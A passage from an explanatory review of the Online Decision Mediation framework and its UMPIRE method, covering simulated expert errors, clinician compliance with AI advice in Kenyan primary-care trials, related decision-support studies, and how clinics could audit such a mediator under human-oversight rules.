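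Jarrett and colleagues conclude that all three features are crucial, and the experiments give good evidence that they work well together. But none of the tested versions keeps the discount while replacing the function *g* with a simpler one, and the strength of the discount, κ, stays at its default throughout. The experiments therefore support lowering the request cost when mutual information is high, but they don't show that the formula from Theorem 1 is needed.

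In the synthetic task, Jarrett and colleagues made the expert less consistent by adding noise to the sine function before rounding. UMPIRE's lead shrank as the noise grew, because the noise made it harder to estimate what the model could learn. They note that medical diagnosis is also noisy, especially early in a disease, and that UMPIRE's lead is slightly smaller on the two medical datasets.

UMPIRE's lead also shrinks when the penalty for a request is low, because the greedy rule then makes many requests anyway. A clinic that set a low penalty for second opinions would therefore gain less from UMPIRE than the main results suggest.

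Other changes made less difference. Performance levelled off at about 64 posterior samples, well below the 256 used in the main experiments. In the synthetic task, UMPIRE also beat ε-request and the matched method when their request rates were doubled.

Jarrett and colleagues name poor early performance as one of ODM's two main limitations (the other is that people may not follow the machine's advice). An online learner makes many exploratory decisions at first, and UMPIRE starts almost from scratch. The plots of average loss hide some of this early period because each point averages over a fifth of the run, or 400 patients. The researchers suggest, but did not test, training the model on existing records before using it with patients. A hospital could often do that, but UMPIRE's advantage would probably be smaller, since a model that starts with less uncertainty has less to gain from well-chosen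 requests.

### A simulated human with random mistakes

Jarrett and colleagues argue that the pattern and frequency of the human's mistakes do not affect the basic structure of the problem. To support this, they repeated the experiments with a human who was wrong 90% of the time, and UMPIRE again had the lowest regret and the fewest errors of each kind. On the Alzheimer's data, it made 185 erroneous acceptances, against 611 for the greedy rule. These tables omit the matched method, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from choosing the right patients.

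The error rates are odd. A person who is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible decisions, and a person who is wrong 90% of the time does worse than random guessing in all six tasks. On the telescope data, a mediator could reverse that person's answers and be right 90% of the time, but UMPIRE cannot learn to do this.

For Alzheimer's disease, a 50% error rate is plausible. In *Evaluation of the prospective use of blood biomarkers for Alzheimer’s disease*, Palmqvist, Salvadó and colleagues (2025) checked doctors' diagnoses against markers in the fluid around the brain and spine. Primary care doctors were right about whether the patient had the disease in 58% of cases, and dementia experts in 74%. The two groups saw different patients, and the comparison did not cover how far the disease had progressed. Still, the experts were wrong about a quarter of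 the time, whereas ODM treats its expert as infallible.

The more serious problem is that the simulated doctor is as likely to misdiagnose an obvious case as a puzzling one, so the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

In an invented example with three possible diagnoses, suppose the model misdiagnoses about 20 patients in 100 and the junior doctor about 50. If the doctor's mistakes are random, both will misdiagnose about 10 of the same patients and give the same wrong diagnosis for about 5. But suppose the doctor finds the same patients hard as the model does, and gives the same wrong diagnosis for 16 of the model's 20 mistakes. A confident model accepts a diagnosis it agrees with, so up to 16 wrong diagnoses could go unchallenged instead of 5, although neither has become less accurate.

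Real mistakes depend on the case. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to label the images in two standard datasets. The workers often confused similar classes, such as trucks and cars, and their mistakes depended on the particular image, a pattern that the usual random noise does not reproduce. Researchers still often use random noise as a shortcut. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) attributes this to the lack of large public datasets with several experts' decisions, and proposes simulated experts whose errors depend on the features of each case.

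Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) found a strong overlap between human and machine mistakes in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*. They trained five neural networks to classify skin lesions, and all five misclassified the same 823 images. If each network's mistakes had been random, all five would have been expected to share about three at most. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, then assessed 190 of the misclassified images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. They were right 29.6% of the time on the first group and 66.2% on the second. Comparing only images that every network got wrong with images that every network got right exaggerates the overlap, and some of the difficult images were blurred.

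These dermatologists correspond to ODM's senior doctor, the expert. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a mediator will tend to ask for help with the patients the expert is most likely to misdiagnose, and then train on the answers. The synthetic noise test does not cover this risk because it counts whatever answer the expert gives as correct, even though its noise mainly affects borderline cases.

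The overlap is far from complete, however. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), panels of three people and an AI model judged the same AI safety cases. The panels were right on 62.5% of cases and the model on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 21% to 22% of cases, depending on the model used, compared with about 13% if their mistakes had been independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, against 0.60 between two models. A person and a machine can still correct many of each other's mistakes, though fewer than the ODM simulation implies.

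The simulated human's error rate also stays the same from the first patient to the last, although the ODM formalism allows it to change. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) give a deferral system a recent record of whether its human expert was right. When the expert's reliability shifts, the system allocates decisions better than earlier methods do. A mediator could keep a similar record for the junior doctor, but only for patients it sent to the senior doctor, because it would not otherwise learn whether the junior doctor was right.

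A better test of UMPIRE would use real junior doctors' diagnoses of the same patients. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose an audit that would collect this kind of data for hospitals considering a language model. Clinicians would record their diagnoses before seeing the model's, and the hospital would count how often both are right, only one is wrong, or both are wrong. The researchers know of no published counts of this kind for a hospital's own cases.

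Such an audit needs many cases. In their worked example, clinicians are wrong 9.5% of the time and the model 7.5%, and the hospital wants to confirm that shared mistakes are at most 1.2 times as common as they would be by chance. Even if the mistakes were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would confirm this only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases 60% of the time.

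## Responsibility, ignored advice and human oversight, 2022 to 2026

Jarrett and colleagues argue that a clinic still needs the junior doctor even if the mediator learns to predict the senior doctor's diagnoses. In most healthcare systems, they say, a person must answer for a cancer diagnosis and bear its legal, ethical and financial consequences.

ODM always leaves a doctor responsible. The junior doctor is responsible if the mediator accepts their diagnosis, and the senior doctor is responsible if it makes a request. If the mediator intervenes, the junior doctor remains responsible, because the mediator only proposes a diagnosis, which the doctor may reject.

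The formula for system risk assumes that the junior doctor always adopts the mediator's proposal, so it doesn't account for the doctor's freedom to refuse. Jarrett and colleagues put compliance outside the scope of their work, on the grounds that the mediator's job ends once it has made the proposal. But their case for keeping the junior doctor depends on the doctor being able to refuse, because someone who adopts every proposal is only nominally responsible.

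### What refusal does to the costs

A small change to the formula shows how much compliance matters. Suppose the junior doctor follows a proposal with probability *c*, whether or not it is right. The expected cost of intervening becomes

$$c\,\big(1-\hat\pi(\hat y\mid x)\big)+(1-c)\,\big(1-\hat\pi(\tilde y\mid x)\big)+k_{\text{int}}$$

For the patient in the earlier worked example, the model gave its own diagnosis a probability of 0.55 and the junior doctor's 0.30. With a penalty of 0.1, intervening has an expected loss of 0.80 − 0.25*c*, where *c* is the share of proposals the doctor follows. The expected loss is 0.70 for accepting and 0.60 for requesting. The greedy mediator should therefore intervene only if the doctor follows more than 80% of proposals. If the doctor follows fewer than 40%, intervening is worse than accepting. A mediator that assumes full compliance will therefore make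 too few requests when the doctor often ignores its advice.

Refusal can also improve the result when the doctor rejects wrong proposals more often than right ones. If the same doctor adopts the proposal 90% of the time when it is right, but only 40% of the time when their own diagnosis was right, the expected cost of intervening falls to about 0.43, compared with 0.55 under full compliance.

A mediator could estimate *c* without the senior doctor, because it could see after every intervention whether the junior doctor had changed the diagnosis. It would still need the senior doctor to judge whether the refusals were wise.

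### AI Consult in Kenya

Some of the best evidence on ignored advice comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks an officer's notes after each section. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they can leave their decision unchanged.

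In ODM's terms, the tool can accept or intervene but cannot make a request. It relies on a general language model with instructions about Kenyan guidelines and doesn't learn from the cases it checks.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Penda randomly assigned access within each of 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

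Patients did not report a clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain the difference. Only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The tool made little difference in the opening weeks. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same rate as in a comparison group of officers for whom the tool ran without showing its alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, adjusted its thresholds, coached officers and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

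The effect on diagnostic errors rose from 6% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, to 16% afterwards, although the underlying language model stayed the same. Compliance was probably not the only cause, since Penda had also changed the model's instructions, but a test of the model alone would have missed most of what Penda had to fix.

Some officers ignored alerts for reasons unrelated to their judgement of the advice. They wrote up visits late, so an alert about a prescription could appear after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Early in the rollout, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool had raised several red alerts, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer had seen them. ODM cannot represent a proposal that arrives too late or goes unseen.

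ODM also leaves out what the junior doctor learns from being corrected. Over the study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, and did not fall among those without it. The corrections also took time, with a median visit of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. A constant penalty for intervening accounts for the extra minutes but not for the mistakes the officer later avoids.

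*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of patient outcomes, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

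Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate the effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

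Officers with the tool wrote better records, and expert reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. However, the interface let officers copy suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. ODM measures success by the number of wrong diagnoses, but the trial suggests that fewer recorded errors may not mean measurably healthier patients.

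A panel of physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Officers rejected the advice outright 232 times, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses involved following it in part or in full. Clinicians often follow advice only in part, which a single probability like *c* cannot represent.

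A clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that she had referred a child to a specialist for a condition she would have missed without the tool. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A few such cases could be real and important without showing up in a trial of this size.

Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to give better advice than GPT-4o. That would help with the 4% of alerts that were unsafe or inappropriate, but not necessarily with the good advice that officers disregarded.

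### Advice that depends on the person

ODM treats each patient as a separate decision, so the best proposal is the one most likely to match the expert's. In a longer task, a person who follows correct advice on the first step may still do badly, because that step can lead to a situation they can't handle.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) studied this in chess in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. A strong program such as Stockfish recommends the move that is best if both sides then play perfectly. Weaker players who follow that advice may reach a position that only an expert could win, and then make mistakes. The researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given strength move and how their games end. Their assistant recommends the move with the best expected result if the player being advised makes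 all the later moves.

In simulated games with one intervention, players rated 800 (roughly beginners) had a win rate over 2% better with this advice than with Stockfish's. For players rated 2400 (around master level), the gain was only 0.3%. Stockfish's moves became the better choice when the assistant intervened often enough, because the player then made fewer of the later moves. For players rated 800, the new method stayed ahead until the assistant chose about half of the moves.

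Twenty people then played 600 games from selected positions. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the assistant's move than after Stockfish's or a move typical of their own level. Players rated above 2000 did equally well after the assistant's move and Stockfish's. The researchers had chosen positions where they predicted a gain of at least 20%, so the results don't show how much the method would help in ordinary games.

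The experiment also assumes compliance, as ODM does. Players started from the position after the recommended move, so they could not reject it. Narayanan and colleagues list this as a limitation and point to separate research on designing recommendations for people who follow only some of them.

The chess result may make little difference to a single diagnosis, but it matters more for treatment. In an invented example, a senior doctor might prefer a drug that works best with frequent dose changes, while a junior doctor working alone would get better results with a simpler one. A mediator trained to predict the senior doctor's choices would propose the first drug.

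Another approach removes the option of ignoring the machine. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the machine makes a shortlist and the person must choose from it. The researchers tested this with a game in which a fire spreads across a ten-by-ten grid of forest and the player puts out one burning tile at a time. A trained AI scores every burning tile, and the shortlist contains those that score close enough to the best one. A setting called ε determines how close they must be. At 0 the player has almost no choice, and at 1 they can choose any burning tile.

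The study had 1,600 participants, who played 16,000 games. The AI alone did much better than people alone. At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, people choosing from the shortlist did 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the AI, without having to judge when to trust it. The gain over the AI was small and came from one simple game.

A shortlist is hard to reconcile with the argument that a person must answer for the decision. A doctor can hardly be responsible for missing the right diagnosis if the machine has removed it from the list. Finding the best ε also requires the final scores of many games, whereas a clinic using ODM seldom learns how its decisions turned out.

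The same lack of feedback limits Modiste, a tool that learns which kind of support helps which person, because it needs the correct answer after every case. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, tested it with 80 people on image and multiple-choice questions. For each question, it chose whether to show the person a model's answer, nothing or, in some tests, a summary of other people's answers. On the image task, where the researchers had made each kind of support unreliable for some images, a version of Modiste beat every fixed policy. On the multiple-choice questions, it did about as well as always showing the language model's answer. Unlike UMPIRE, Modiste adapts to the individual.

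Modiste and the chess study address closely related problems, but neither cites *Online Decision Mediation*. Jarrett later co-authored work on the Habermas Machine, which uses AI to draft statements that people with opposing opinions can agree on. This is a different problem from choosing between a person's decision and an expert's.

### Who audits the mediator

ODM is a way to ration expert attention in human oversight. A hospital or a company that uses AI has far more decisions than its experts can review, and choosing cases by weighing the chance of an error against the expert time a review takes is better than choosing them at random or in order of arrival. The same method could select a machine's decisions for human review, if its assumptions about errors and feedback also held there.

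But the mediator also determines which cases the expert sees. The senior doctor sees those on which the model was uncertain or had most to learn, and can't tell from them how many confident mistakes go unchallenged.

The Kenyan data show how much can remain hidden. Korom and colleagues compared the tool's final alert with the physicians' ratings of the same visit:

| Final alert in that category | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
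|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Errors were more than twice as common after a red alert as after a green one, but physicians also found a diagnostic error in a fifth of the visits where the tool had no remaining concern about the diagnosis. An expert who reviewed only red alerts would have missed all of these. Clinic staff filed only 12 incident reports in ten weeks, so those reports would not have revealed the scale of the problem either. The researchers could measure it because they chose visits for review at random, whatever colour the tool had shown.

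A clinic using a mediator would need a similar audit, in which someone other than the mediator picks a random sample of accepted and corrected decisions and sends them to an expert. Suppose 5% of the diagnoses a mediator accepts are wrong. Checking 60 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, but estimating the error rate reliably would take several hundred checks. At the paper's request cost of 0.6, even 60 checks would count as much as 36 wrong diagnoses.

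Under the regret formula, most of this counts as waste. Once the model matches the senior doctor, every audit of a routine case adds to regret, even though the clinic may have no other way to confirm that the model still matches. Some of the later theory uses random requests to guarantee learning, and these could also serve as audits if the clinic kept making them after they were no longer needed for learning.

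The auditors would also need to check each other. When two physicians rated the same Kenyan visit, their agreement on whether it contained a diagnostic error was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the errors after green alerts may therefore be differences of opinion. Treating a single senior doctor's answer as always correct, as ODM does, would hide that disagreement.

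European law addresses the reverse arrangement, in which a person checks the machine. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

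ODM's interventions are compatible with the right to override, because the junior doctor can reject a proposal. The wildfire shortlist, as tested, is not, because players could not choose anything outside it. Acceptance is harder to classify, because when the mediator accepts a decision, the junior doctor sees no objection and may take that as confirmation, while the senior doctor sees nothing.

A right to override also protects patients only if people use it on the right cases. In the Kenyan trial, officers entirely rejected 23% of the red alerts, although the panel found only 4% unsafe or inappropriate. The junior doctor is poorly placed to oversee the mediator, because the clinic introduced it to catch that doctor's mistakes. Effective oversight would need someone who can see a random sample of all the mediator's decisions and has the authority to change its costs or switch it off.
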